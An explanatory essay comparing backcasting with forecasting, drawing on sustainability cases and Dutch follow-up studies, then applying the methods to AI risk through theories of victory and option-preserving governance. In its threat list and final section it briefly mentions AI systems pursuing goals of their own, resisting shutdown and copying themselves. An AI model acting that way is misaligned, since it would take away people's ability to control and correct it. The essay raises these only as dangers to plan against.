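# When backcasting works better than forecasting, and whether AI risk is such a case

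## What backcasting and forecasting are, and when scholars prefer backcasting

Backcasting is a planning method that starts from a desired future and works back to the decisions needed to reach it. Forecasters instead start from present conditions and trends and estimate what is likely to happen. Planners have used backcasting since the 1970s, mostly for energy, transport and the environment. Scholars in futures studies, the field concerned with how people can reason about the future, have argued that backcasting suits some kinds of problem better than others. Whether it suits the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is an open question, and the answer depends on what the method requires.

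A couple who rent a flat and want to buy one have been saving 300 euros a month for some years. If they forecast, they assume they will keep saving at this rate and find that in ten years they will have another 36,000 euros, ignoring interest. If they backcast, they start with the deposit they want, say 60,000 euros in ten years, divide it by 120 months and find that they need to save 500 euros a month. They can then work out what to change this year to save the extra 200 euros a month, such as moving to a cheaper flat, taking a second job or giving up the car.

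According to *Backcasting* (2026), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, most corporate executives who plan for the longer term forecast by plotting past and present figures and extending the curve over the planning period. Backcasters offer a scenario to aim for, which becomes more likely as more people work towards it, whereas weather forecasters don't affect the weather.

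The couple could also save without a target sum. They would save what they can and agree to reconsider if the rent rises by a tenth or one of them changes jobs. In forward adaptive methods, the planner likewise sets no fixed end state, acts on present knowledge, watches for agreed signs and revises the plan when they appear.

A backcaster's goal is whatever the future must satisfy. It can be a full description (this street, three rooms), a numerical target (60,000 euros) or a set of limits (never more than a third of income on housing). The path is the sequence of decisions and events that links the present to the goal, and the horizon is the time the planner has left to meet it. A planner can also look back from an undesirable future and work out how to avoid it, as Quist (2007) notes in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, a Delft doctoral thesis that traces the method's history. That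 variant matters for AI, which people mostly discuss as a risk.

The methods also differ in the questions they answer. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sorted futures studies by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how a specific target can be reached. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, describe the type of scenario that suits each question. Predictive scenarios address what will happen and deal with probability and causation. Explorative scenarios address what can happen, usually through a set of widely different futures that an organisation uses to prepare itself. Normative scenarios address how a specific target can be reached, and some keep the existing structures of society while others break them. Researchers can develop a normative scenario for fulfilling a goal without judging whether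 the goal is good.

Forecasting answers the question of what will happen, and backcasting the question of how to reach a target. This scheme has no separate category for forward adaptive methods, but they depend on the question of what can happen, since nobody can choose which signs to watch without some list of possible developments. Börjeson and colleagues point out that, in practice, a single study can contain several types of scenario.

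### From energy planning to a general method

Backcasting began as a criticism of energy forecasts. In the 1970s, energy planners extrapolated past consumption, predicted rapid growth, and proposed large fossil and nuclear plants to meet it. Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, objected that future demand is mainly a result of present policy, which would mean the planners were partly forecasting their own decisions. In publications from 1976 and 1977, he proposed describing one or more desirable energy futures and then working back to the policies that would lead to them, which he called "backwards-looking analysis". Quist identifies the "normative forecasting" that Erich Jantsch described in 1967 as a predecessor, but the first body of work using the method was the studies that followed Lovins, on societies with low energy demand and renewable supply.

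The name came from John Robinson in Canada, who wrote of "energy backcasting" in 1982 and in 1990 extended the idea to sustainability at large. Robinson did not want blueprints. He wanted planners to compare how feasible different futures are, and what each would mean for society, politics and the environment. Geurs and van Wee (2004), in *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making*, lay out his general procedure of 1990 in seven steps:

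1. Determine the objectives: the purpose of the analysis, its scope, and the number and type of scenarios.
2. Specify goals, constraints and targets, in numbers where possible.
3. Describe the present system and the forces that drive it.
4. Specify the exogenous variables, those the planner takes as given, such as population and economic growth.
5. Undertake the scenario analysis: work out the end point and the points between, and repeat until they are consistent.
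6. Determine the implementation requirements: the policies, institutions and behaviour that the scenario needs.
7. Undertake the impact analysis: compare the social, economic and environmental results with the goals, and go back if they do not match.

Two of these steps involve a good deal of forecasting. Describing the present system's driving forces and choosing a figure for economic growth over thirty years both require some estimate of what is likely. Geurs and van Wee followed the procedure in the Dutch part of a study on environmentally sustainable transport by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their goal was a transport system in 2030 that emitted 80% less carbon dioxide and 90% less nitrogen oxides than in 1990. Before they worked back from that goal, they built a business-as-usual scenario to 2030, which assumed economic growth of 2 to 2.5% a year and a population 14% larger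 than in 1990.

They also found that Robinson's steps, and most backcasting studies up to then, paid little attention to the timing of events between the base year and the target year. A planner could end up with an attractive vision of 2030 and a list of policies, but no dates for them. Timing matters a great deal in transport because, by their estimate, it takes at least 15 to 30 years to renew a whole stock of road vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft. Introducing a measure ten years late may therefore mean missing the target altogether. To address this, they added time-paths, as a European transport study had done shortly before.

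During the 1990s the centre of backcasting research moved to Sweden and the Netherlands. Swedish researchers, who had studied alternative energy futures since the oil crisis, supplied much of the theory, above all Karl Dreborg in *Essence of Backcasting* (1996). The Dutch introduced participation through a government programme on sustainable technology, which ran from 1993 to 2001. It involved companies, public interest groups and other affected parties in drawing up the desired future, on the view that the vision could be realised only if the people with the knowledge and resources shared it. A successor project on sustainable households was meant to do all its backcasting in a single workshop, but Quist reports that the backcasting took up a large part of the project.

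The method has since become common in sustainability research. Kishita and colleagues counted 753 papers on backcasting from 1973 to 2022 in Scopus, a database of academic literature. They warn that the term has no standard meaning, so two "backcasting studies" may have little in common beyond working backward from a future to the present.

### Dreborg's conditions

Dreborg argued that forecasters seldom find solutions that break a trend, because they build on dominant trends, which will continue unless someone acts to change them. He added that people's ideas of what is possible or reasonable may be a major obstacle to change, and that a detailed picture of a different future can widen the range of options they are willing to consider. From this he argued that backcasting is particularly useful under five conditions. The list follows Quist's account of them.

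1. The problem is complex and persistent. Quist's explanation is that such problems involve many actors with different interests, and technical and social changes that depend on one another, whereas forecasts are reliable only for well-defined, fairly stable systems and over short periods.
2. Dominant trends are part of the problem. A forecaster who extends those trends carries the problem into the picture of the future, and the remaining task is to adapt to it.
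3. Externalities are at play, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people other than those who decide. Markets do not deal with these satisfactorily, so private decisions added together cannot be expected to produce the wanted future.
4. There is a need for major change. Forecasting directs attention to marginal adjustments, and a goal that requires structural change (in institutions, incentives or technology, beyond adjustments within the present system) lies outside that search.
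5. The horizon is long enough, and the scope wide enough, to leave room for choice. Radical alternatives take a long time to develop, and over a short period decisions already made settle most of what happens.

Dutch transport was a problem well suited to backcasting. Between 1990 and 2000, car traffic in the Netherlands grew by about 25% despite government policies to curb it, and carbon dioxide emissions from transport rose by about 30% against an official target of no growth. Drivers did not bear most of the harm from their exhaust. Geurs and van Wee concluded that the country could meet its environmental criteria only with much more technical development, stringent changes in behaviour and changes in international economic structures. They chose 2030 as the target year because a much earlier date would have left too little time to put the measures in place. A short-term forecast of car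 traffic would have been easier to produce and probably accurate, but it would not have shown how to cut emissions by 80%.

In *Backcasting*, Holmberg and Robèrt (2000) give a shorter list than Dreborg's. They developed their planning framework with a network of companies and The Natural Step, an organisation founded in Sweden. They hold that backcasting is particularly helpful when problems are complex and present trends are part of the problem, and they leave out externalities, the need for major change and a long time horizon. Under their version, backcasting would suit a complex problem that present trends make worse even if it had to be solved within two years, though such a problem wouldn't meet Dreborg's condition of a long horizon. Which version is right therefore matters to anyone who expects very capable AI systems soon.

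Neither version rests on a test that compared backcasting with forecasting on the same problem. Dreborg argued from the nature of the problems, and he thought backcasting should be judged mainly as a source of ideas anyway. He had sustainability problems in mind, which in his view combine all five characteristics, so the fact that they satisfy the conditions is not evidence for the conditions. For other subjects, the conditions are reasonable hypotheses about when backcasting helps, but someone has to check whether the reasons behind them still hold.

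*Backcasting* (2012), a commentary by The Cynefin Co, a consultancy that works on decisions in complex situations, observes that the literature often deals with issues on which analysis can produce a high degree of agreement. An energy planner may have no idea how to win political support for a policy, but scientists and engineers can determine whether the necessary steps are feasible. Dreborg takes this for granted in listing the conditions, but the same may not be true at all outside the original setting. If experts cannot agree whether a step is technically possible, a planner can satisfy all five conditions and still be unable to work back very far.

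The list also has no weights or thresholds. Dreborg called backcasting "particularly useful" under these conditions, which leaves open whether meeting three of the five is enough. The conditions also overlap. Where a dominant trend causes the problem, major change will often be necessary too, and counting these as two separate reasons would be a mistake.

### Three AI problems and six tests

"AI risk" covers problems that need separate treatment, because one method may not suit them all. Loss of control means highly capable AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. Misuse means people use AI to do serious harm, such as through cyber attacks or biology. Concentration of power means a few people, firms or states gain lasting control of power and wealth through AI. Keeping a few dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, for example, is a different sort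 of goal from a lasting balance of power between states.

These problems differ little in complexity, since each involves many firms, governments and users and mixes technical with political change. Dreborg's other conditions distinguish them better, and a planner can apply them by asking the same questions about each problem. Do present trends lead away from the goal? Would adjustments be enough, or must structures change? Do those who cause the harm escape its consequences? Is there enough time to take another path, and does the planner have enough influence to bring it about? The last question includes influence because a long horizon is of little use to a planner who can't change anything.

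Two further tests come from reasons not to use backcasting. The first is whether the goal is clear enough to work back from. Geurs and van Wee cite the OECD's view that forecasting is appealing where setting goals may be controversial, or where the desired goals are unknown or seem unattainable. But Kishita and colleagues count conflicts of value among the situations that suit backcasting. Both can be right if a backcasting exercise helps people find a goal they can share, but then it has to do so before it can produce a plan.

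The remaining test is how fast conditions change. Rapid change can undermine backcasting, because a path planned over fifteen years may depend on facts that no longer hold after one. It also undermines long-range forecasts, so it is a poor reason to prefer forecasting. If it favours any approach, it favours forward adaptive methods.

Some of these tests matter more than others. A planner who has no goal, not even a limit to stay within, cannot backcast, however well the problem does on the other tests. If externalities are only a small part of the problem, that removes one reason to prefer backcasting but doesn't rule it out. Planners can also use both methods. The Swedish researchers Mattias Höjer and Lars-Göran Mattsson argued in 2000 that forecasting and backcasting complement each other, and they included a forecasting step in their own backcasting procedure.

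## What would show that backcasting does better, and what has been measured

Anyone can score a forecast once its date has passed. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, rain should fall on about seventy of them. A backcast can't be scored this way. A planner who describes a transport system with 80% lower emissions in 2030 hasn't predicted it, so hasn't made a mistake if emissions rise instead.

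Accuracy is not enough to judge even a forecast, because people act on forecasts. If an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse and persuades the city to repair it, the forecast turns out false but was very useful. A forecast can also come true for a bad reason, if the forecasters are partly predicting their own decisions, as Lovins said of the energy planners.

Comparing the methods takes yardsticks on which either could do well or badly. Four seem reasonable:

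- New options found: did the planners think of workable measures that a similar group using another method would have missed?
- Decisions changed: did a ministry, firm or household do something differently as a result?
- Goals reached: did the world end up closer to the goal than it otherwise would have?
- Errors avoided: did the planners drop a measure that would have failed, or notice an obstacle in time?

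Researchers can count the options a workshop produces that same week and count decisions within a few years, but they can't check whether a goal for 2050 has been met until 2050. Avoided errors are hard to count at any time, because researchers can detect them only if a comparable group made those errors.

The backcasting literature covers these measures unevenly. Kishita and colleagues sort what a project can produce into content (visions, pathways, models), learning among participants, and outcomes such as changed decisions or new activities. Their list is long but doesn't include whether anyone reached the goal.

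Even reaching the goal would not show that backcasting did better. Van der Voorn's Rotterdam doctoral thesis, *Backcasting for Transformative Water Management* (2023), gives the example of sea walls, which can protect a coast in the short term but increase the danger in the long term because more families move in behind them. A planner whose goal was "no flooding by 2040" could succeed and still leave people worse off in 2060.

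### Can a backcast turn out to be wrong?

Dreborg placed backcasting in the "context of discovery". Philosophers of science use this phrase for how people come upon an idea, and "context of justification" for how they test it. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said he thought of benzene's ring structure during a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was not evidence for the ring, but chemists could test the structure by other means. If a backcast is also a source of ideas, it seems unfair to demand that it be true.

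This is true of some parts of a backcasting study but not others. No observation can refute the statement that people want a certain future, though they may change their minds. The path to that future can be refuted, because it amounts to a claim that these people will reach the goal if they take these steps by these dates. The couple who planned to save 500 euros a month for ten years made such a claim. If they save the money every month and still don't have 60,000 euros at the end, their plan was wrong.

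Dreborg's claim that backcasting leads people to solutions forecasters seldom find is also about discovery, but it is still an empirical claim. Someone could test whether groups who backcast produce better options than groups who forecast. In the context of discovery, a backcaster doesn't have to prove that the vision will come true, but the claim that backcasting is a good way to discover things still needs evidence.

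Backcasts are hard to refute because a missed goal can nearly always be explained in two ways: either the path would not have led to the goal, or nobody followed it. If the couple stop saving after a year, their arithmetic may still have been right. A defender of the method can always say that the plan wasn't followed, and a critic can reply that a plan people won't follow is a bad plan. Planners could avoid this dispute by writing down beforehand who should take which step by when, and what result would count against the path, but few have much incentive to do so. One Dutch project did at least set an interim target for a date that has now passed.

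### Three Dutch projects, five to ten years later

Quist studied what remains of backcasting projects after five to ten years. Earlier evaluators had mostly studied learning among participants soon after a project ended, and the longest follow-up he found came three years after completion. For three projects on food and farming, he read the project documents and interviewed participants and outside experts. He then mapped later activities in research, business, government and public interest groups, counting both those that came directly out of a project and those on which it had only some influence.

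| | Novel Protein Foods | Sustainable Household Nutrition | Multiple Sustainable Land-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1993–1996 | 1998–2000 | 1994–1997 |
| Subject | alternatives to meat | how households buy, cook and eat | farming combined with nature, water and recreation |
| Budget | about €2 million | about €200,000 | about €2 million |
| People taking part | 100–150 | 40–50 | 100–150 |
| Visions developed | one | three | one |
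| Later activity | substantial | very limited | substantial |

The protein project's parent programme was looking for technologies that would meet people's needs with a twentieth of the environmental burden, and meat was an obvious target. Consultants identified fifteen categories of protein source and processing technique. The project team narrowed these to seven options, dropping meat grown from tissue early on because it needed too much energy and the technology was too immature. The team estimated that the seven options would burden the environment 10 to 30 times less than pork. The vision was that such foods would replace 5% of Dutch meat consumption by 2005 and 40% by 2035.

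A research programme called Profetas followed, running from 1999 to 2004 with nearly fifty people and around three million guilders (about 1.5 million euros) of outside funding. The food company DSM developed an ingredient from mould protein, but postponed its launch at the end of 2004, when a supermarket price war had made meat very cheap. Boekos, then the main Dutch producer of vegetarian protein foods, started several projects until another food group bought it in 2001 and closed everything that wasn't meat. The dairy firm Campina launched a meat alternative made from milk protein in 2005 and spent three million euros on marketing it. The Ministry of Agriculture, which had helped fund Profetas, later decided to leave the subject to the market. Quist attributes this partly to the ministry's growing awareness that the new foods might compete with meat.

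The interim target was missed, judging by the only measure Quist gives. Consumption of meat alternatives was growing by 10 to 15% a year, but their share was still below 5%. Profetas had meanwhile abandoned the 40% goal. That goal may still have been reachable, because going from 5% to 40% in thirty years requires growth of about 7% a year if total consumption stays flat, which was less than the market was then achieving. But this argument extends a trend for thirty years, which backcasters advise against.

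The project's record on finding new options is mixed. Meat alternatives were not on the Dutch food research agenda in the early 1990s, and the demanding goal gave people a reason to look for them. But the fifteen categories came from desk research and expert interviews, before the team had worked out its detailed vision. Consultants could have produced the same list for a client who only wanted to know what was technically possible.

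The evidence on decisions is better, because Quist could trace some of them. In 1995 the board of the Dutch national research council wanted to fund a multidisciplinary programme on an environmental issue. A small group that included the chair of the backcasting programme discussed possible topics and suggested building on the backcasting programme's first results, which included the protein work. The project seems to have influenced what the council funded, though the council would probably have funded something anyway. The connection with Campina is much weaker. One of Quist's interviewees thought research results had drawn the company into the market, but Quist also reports that an independent inventor had sold Campina the patent.

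In the land-use project, planners chose the region around Winterswijk as a pilot area. The programme that followed involved 50 to 100 organisations and farmers and raised between five and ten million euros. Other regions developed their own visions from the same idea, and plans for parts of the Winterswijk region adopted some of its principles. Companies took part in research but did not go on to make larger investments, and European market rules were an obstacle.

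In the household project, participants developed three visions and proposals for further work in two workshops, and they had more say over the content than most participants in the larger projects. But funding bodies rejected the proposals, and the visions faded away. Quist counts all three projects as successful on their immediate results, since each produced visions, learning and an agenda for action, so those results alone would not have shown how differently the projects turned out.

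Even in the two projects with substantial follow-up, Quist found only niches after five to ten years. He calls them possible stepping stones and does not claim that the wider change will follow. So the projects changed decisions, but there is little sign that they moved Dutch food or farming far towards the goals. He did not measure whether the projects avoided errors.

### How much the follow-up shows

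Quist tested propositions about why some projects lead to more follow-up activity than others. The cases confirmed, among other things, that it helps to have a single vision, protection from senior managers, and a "vision champion", someone who promotes the vision within his or her networks. But "confirmed" here means only that the two projects with a lot of follow-up differed from the third in these ways. Quist lists eleven differences, including a budget ten times as large, and acknowledges that his results don't allow him to rank the factors. The data therefore can't rule out that money explains most of the difference in follow-up.

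Nor can the study show how often backcasting leads to follow-up. Quist began with an overview of Dutch projects in nineteen entries and rated the follow-up of each. Only two received the top rating, and he selected both because he wanted to see how follow-up comes about. Three received a minus, one of them with a question mark, and five received only a question mark. The overview also left out any project that had stopped before its planned end. Selecting cases this way is sensible for studying how a process works, but two out of three should not be read as a success rate for backcasting.

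Quist had also worked on two of the projects, as a junior member of the protein team and as the researcher who ran the household project. This is a reason for caution, though the household project is the one that achieved almost nothing, so he is unlikely to have been protecting his own work.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. If a government spends two million euros on bringing together a hundred or more people from ministries, companies and universities, some of them will probably start new projects whatever method they use. Quist reports that without government money, most of the later activities would not have happened, or only to a very limited extent. He also says that looking backwards from the future is the least developed part of the approach. He was therefore following up a combination of a vision, broad participation, research and money, and we don't know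 how much working backwards contributed.

Later work has not filled the gap. Kishita and colleagues describe five projects from Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden to illustrate a framework for designing backcasting studies. A Dutch project on sustainable lifestyles had no clear impact in the Netherlands. Another Dutch project, on food consumption, led only to proposals, although other researchers replicated the approach. The food project appears to be Quist's household project, so it shouldn't count as a second disappointment. In Japan, one team wrote reports for policymakers about a low-carbon society, and another showed its energy visions for a city to households there and collected their reactions. The Swedish project was too recent to judge. All five had end dates between 2035 and 2050, so none could yet have reached or missed its final goal.

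Kishita and colleagues also summarise a 2023 framework by van der Voorn and co-authors for evaluating participatory backcasting projects on climate after they end. It has four dimensions: inputs and settings, process and methods, results, and impact. The framework usefully separates results, such as a vision, from impact, such as a ministry changing its budget because of that vision. Quist's household project would do fairly well on results and badly on impact.

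Van der Voorn devotes a chapter of his thesis to ten cases of backcasting for climate adaptation on three continents. Comparing more cases should make it easier to find out which features of a backcasting project matter. But it can't establish that backcasting projects do better than projects using forecasts, because every project in the comparison used backcasting.

The people who evaluate the method are often those who develop it. Quist co-supervised van der Voorn's thesis and wrote the design framework with two others. One practical reason for this overlap is that published reports often leave out what an evaluator needs. Kishita and colleagues note that supplementary data have to come from interviews with the original researchers or from their direct involvement. These researchers have published disappointing results, which suggests that they are candid about their own work. Still, an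 outsider would be more likely to ask whether a cheaper method could have achieved the same.

### From individual tasks to societies

Laboratory experiments can supply the comparison group that the field studies lack. A psychologist can randomly assign half of a group of students to plan an essay forward from today and the other half to plan it back from the deadline, then compare how many in each half finish on time. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference is probably due to the planning method.

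How far the results of such an experiment on people's own tasks apply to societies depends on what it measures. If planning backwards helps people notice steps they would otherwise forget, the benefit could well carry over, because the participants in a national backcasting exercise are also individuals thinking about a sequence of steps. Finishing on time carries over much less well, because the student knows roughly what writing an essay involves, controls every step and has only one deadline. Boekos was actively pursuing the protein vision when another company bought it, and its food technologists could not have prevented that, however motivated they were.

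A related technique is prospective hindsight, in which people imagine that a plan has already failed (or succeeded) and explain why. This is close to backcasting from an undesirable future, and it bears on errors avoided, the hardest of the yardsticks. Counting the reasons people produce is not enough, because a longer list need not be more accurate. To measure accuracy, experimenters need plans whose outcomes they know and the participants don't. Even when people correctly notice a danger, they still have to respond in a way that avoids it. Someone at the Ministry of Agriculture noticed that meat alternatives might compete with meat, and the ministry responded by protecting meat from that competition.

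### What a fair trial would look like

A government could test whether backcasting does better by recruiting cities that share a goal, such as halving car traffic in 25 years, and randomly assigning them to backcasting, planning from forecasts, or forward adaptive planning. All the cities would get the same money, time and background data, and facilitators who believe in the method they are using. The forecasting groups would also have to propose measures, because a forecast alone is not a plan and comparing backcasting with one would unfairly favor backcasting. Judges who don't know which method a city used would rate the proposed measures for novelty and feasibility. Independent researchers would then count the resulting decisions after one, five and ten years, including in cities that gave up halfway.

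This trial would show whether backcasting is better for car traffic. To test Dreborg's conditions, it would also need a problem that meets few of them, such as deciding how many school places a city will need in three years. If the conditions are correct, backcasting should have a clear advantage on traffic and little or none on school places. If it had the same clear advantage on both, the method would be better than Dreborg claimed, and his conditions would be useless for choosing when to apply it.

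The main obstacle is size. Say that 30% of the cities planning from forecasts adopt a major new measure within five years, and that backcasting would raise this to 50%, which would be a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of cities needed for each method is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

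where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard constants for those two percentages. Comparing only two methods on only one problem would therefore take about 180 cities. At two million euros each, the price of the larger Dutch projects, the trial would cost 360 million euros. At the price of the household project it would cost 36 million, but that is the format which led to almost no follow-up.

A trial that measured only new options would be far cheaper. Groups of about six could spend a day on the same problem, and the judges could rate their proposals the following week. About 63 groups for each method would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in the ratings, with the same error risks as before. Such a trial would test Dreborg's claim about discovery quite directly. It is also the only kind that could produce results in time to help someone choose a method for AI, since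 a planner who expects very capable systems within a few years can't wait ten years for a follow-up study.

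## First test: is the goal clear enough to work back from?

Until someone runs such a trial, we have to choose a method for AI based on the nature of the problem, starting with the goal. The OECD finds forecasting more appealing when goals are controversial, unknown or apparently unattainable. Geurs and van Wee add that forecasting appeals to officials because it helps them work out what a politically acceptable measure would do, and because the modest steps that follow tend to look responsible.

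That explains why officials forecast, but a forecast doesn't supply the missing goal. Suppose a forecaster expects three firms to own most of the world's AI computing capacity in 2035. A minister deciding whether to break up those firms still needs a view on whether such concentration would be bad. Forecasting has only postponed the controversy. Postponing it may be sensible if people are likely to agree later, or if everyone would accept the available measures anyway.

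Planners can also work around each part of the OECD's objection. People who disagree about the whole goal may still agree on part of it. People who don't know what they want often know which outcomes they want to avoid. And if a goal seems unattainable, working back from it is one way to find out whether it is, as long as the planner is prepared to accept that it can't be reached.

### Working back without an agreed picture

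A couple looking for a flat may never agree on a street, but they may agree that housing should cost no more than a third of their income and that neither of them should commute for more than an hour. With those two limits, they can reject most of the advertisements they read. Holmberg and Robèrt's planning method similarly starts from a few conditions that any sustainable society would have to meet, and leaves open what that society looks like.

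Alliance-SSD's *Framework for Strategic Sustainable Development*, an outline by researchers who develop the method, lists four such conditions. Three are about nature: people must not keep increasing concentrations of substances from the Earth's crust, concentrations of substances that society makes, or the physical degradation of ecosystems. The fourth is that nothing may systematically undermine people's capacity to meet their needs.

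Alliance-SSD gives several reasons for preferring such principles to a detailed scenario. Large groups find it hard to agree on the details of a distant future, and changes in technology and culture may make those details obsolete. It is also hard to tell whether a given scenario is sustainable, or to compare plans that aim at different scenarios. A chess player likewise aims for checkmate without deciding in advance where the pieces will stand.

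The principles have to be necessary, sufficient to cover the whole goal, general enough to make sense to everyone involved, concrete enough to guide action, and distinct from one another. Alliance-SSD finds the best-known definition of sustainable development too vague to use. The Brundtland Commission, a United Nations body, defined it in 1987 as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. A town planner, for example, could accept this definition and still not know what to build.

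A planner who works from principles loses mainly the order of the steps. A beginner who knows what checkmate is still doesn't know how to open. Holmberg and Robèrt fill part of this gap by advising planners to look for flexible investments that later ones can build on and that pay back fairly soon. For instance, a firm replacing its gas boiler could install large radiators that will also work with a heat pump. But a government couldn't tell from this advice which of two AI safety measures to adopt first.

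AI planners also have trouble finding the principles. Researchers derived the sustainability principles by identifying the basic mechanisms through which people damage the natural system and inserting a "not" into each. They could do this because scientists understand those mechanisms well. For example, if people dig up a metal faster than natural processes bury it again, it accumulates. Nobody has a comparable account of how AI leads to disaster, although there are lists of dangers. A forum post on AI scenario planning by Convergence Analysis, a research group, sorts the threats into intentional misuse, structural pressures such as arms races, accidents, and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Negating these gives four principles that most people would accept, but "no dangerous arms races" is hardly more concrete than the Brundtland definition.

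Planners can also work back from several visions at once. Kishita and colleagues note that backcasting projects differ in how many visions they use, and that one purpose of a project may be to highlight conflicts between goals. In the Netherlands, supporters of a related approach, transition management, recommended working towards different visions at the same time, and the government applied the approach to energy supply. People can take part without giving up their own idea of the good life, and planners can look for steps that every path shares. If one of our couple wants a flat in the city and the other a house by the sea, they need a deposit either way, so they can start saving this month.

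The shared plan stops helping where the paths separate. When one of the people involved gets a job offer in the city, the plan doesn't help them decide whether to accept. Working with several visions may also weaken support for all of them, which is one possible reason the Dutch household project led to so little.

People who can't agree on a goal may still agree on which future they fear, and they can backcast from that instead. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) includes this variant in a method meant for changes over 20 to 100 years. The planner works back from the disaster, asking at each step what must have happened just before, until they reach a decision that somebody can still make differently.

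Working back from a disaster gives little direction. If the couple's only aim is never to face eviction, they can achieve it by moving in with their parents. There may also be a lot to block, because avoiding a disaster means blocking every path to it, while reaching a good outcome takes only one path. Suppose there are five paths to the disaster, each with an independent safeguard that has a 90% chance of holding when tested. If all five are tested, the chance that they all hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

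### Rival pictures of a good AI future

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) partly documents how far people disagree about AI by comparing three manifesto-like texts. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI more capable than humans would probably wipe us out. Another is by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The third is by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on the harm AI does to marginalised people now.

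MIRI's goal is human survival, and it wants an international agreement to halt or strictly regulate the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Andreessen hopes for endless growth in intelligence, energy and wealth, perhaps extending to other stars, and regards regulators as an obstacle. DAIR wants communities to help design the technology that affects them, to be paid for their research work, and to be free to refuse harmful systems even when engineers could build them.

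A backcaster can't easily put a date on any of these pictures. MIRI mostly describes a future to avoid. Andreessen describes a direction, since growth is never complete. DAIR mostly sets out principles about who should take part and on what terms. But the three would lead to different decisions today. If a firm asked for permission to train a much larger model, MIRI would presumably want the government to refuse, and Andreessen would object to the firm having to ask. DAIR would want to know which communities needed the model and who might suffer from it.

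Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text for each camp and call the result a snapshot. People who write manifestos also have reason to emphasise their differences, so ordinary officials and voters may disagree less. But the organisers of AI planning exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, also found that their participants had no shared vision.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also find that writers in all three camps treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the writers' own remedy, and argue that this narrows the policies governments consider. Dreborg expected that picturing a different future would widen people's ideas of what is possible. Both can be right. A planner who compares three futures will probably think of more options than one who starts from a forecast, but may well think of fewer if certain that only one of the three can save us.

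### Theories of victory

People who work on AI risk call a goal and a path to it a "theory of victory". Convergence Analysis defines this as a description of how humanity averts an existential catastrophe, including the events that lead most directly to that outcome. "Existential" here covers extinction, permanent disempowerment and dystopia. Convergence Analysis finds much less published work on theories of victory than on threats, and summarises two collections.

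Hobbhahn and colleagues describe six theories of how AI risk could be overcome. In one, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) turns out to be much easier than expected. In another, a serious accident leads to strict regulation like that of nuclear power. In a third, the United States and China agree on safety standards and enforce them. Räuker and Aird group such theories into five categories that largely overlap with these. In one, a single company builds a minimal safe system and uses it to end the period of acute danger. In another, humanity tries many measures, keeps its institutions adaptable and muddles through.

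Convergence Analysis suggests that a theory of victory should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable. Easy alignment may be plausible, but it doesn't guide action because nobody can decide to make alignment easy, and Convergence Analysis calls it more of a hope than a plan. Muddling through has the same problem to a lesser degree, because almost any measure could count as part of it. An agreement between the United States and China does guide action, since diplomats could do a lot to pursue it, and the doubts are mostly about whether it is plausible.

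Sustainability concerns what happens after the danger first recedes. A 1% chance of catastrophe every year adds up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over a century. Convergence Analysis therefore wants the yearly risk to keep falling. If it started at 1% and each year's risk were a tenth lower than the last, the total risk over all future time would be slightly under 10%. The risk doesn't have to keep falling if it is already low enough, though, since a constant risk of one in ten million a year would add up to only 0.001% over a century.

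This requirement helps a backcaster by excluding goals that are only pauses. A ten-year ban on dangerous systems would fail it unless something better followed. Convergence Analysis accepts that such a short-term plan may still be worth pursuing first, to gain time for a lasting one.

Convergence Analysis also argues that theories of victory may be more useful than descriptions of threats for judging strategies, because it is simpler to design a strategy that achieves one outcome than one that avoids many. This argument is weaker than it looks, because victory under this definition means averting existential catastrophe, so anyone who works back from it still has to block the same routes to disaster. The planner does gain an order of events and a list of the people who have to act.

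### Keeping options open

Another possibility is to put off choosing an end state. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues for delaying events that could force civilisation onto one course, mainly because people don't yet know what rights AI systems should have, if any, or how to divide the resources of space. Very capable AI might make it possible to enforce today's answers indefinitely. The essay recommends preventing autocracy, postponing large claims on space, slowing the "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI), and making new laws and institutions explicitly temporary.

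Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Its members began negotiating definitive agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later. Forethought credits the temporary terms with helping to bring in countries other than the United States. Countries that can't agree on who should control advanced AI might still agree on an arrangement that expires.

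The goal "people in 2045 can still choose between very different futures" sets a limit that a backcaster can use. A diplomat, for example, can work back from it to an expiry clause in next year's treaty. But some rules shouldn't expire. If a ban on AI systems that nobody can shut down expired after twenty years unless parliaments renewed it, one deadlocked parliament might be enough to end it.

Planners also can't keep every option open. Preventing autocracy deliberately closes one, which most people will welcome, but other choices are harder. One way to slow the intelligence explosion is to give a single country a long enough lead that it can pause. Forethought acknowledges that this could make one entity extremely powerful and increase the risk of autocracy. Planners therefore still have to say which options matter most, although that may be easier than agreeing on an ideal society. A large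 part of the essay is about steering towards better outcomes, rather than just keeping options open. Forethought also warns that many of the essay's ideas may be misguided or even harmful.

### Working back from "no AI system that humans cannot shut down"

Suppose it is 2035 and this limit holds, so that people can stop any AI system in the world. To do that, they have to know where it is running, so governments must by then have a register of the data centres able to run the most capable systems. A register is of little use if copies run elsewhere, so developers must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves and prevent the system from copying itself, both of which they can start on now.

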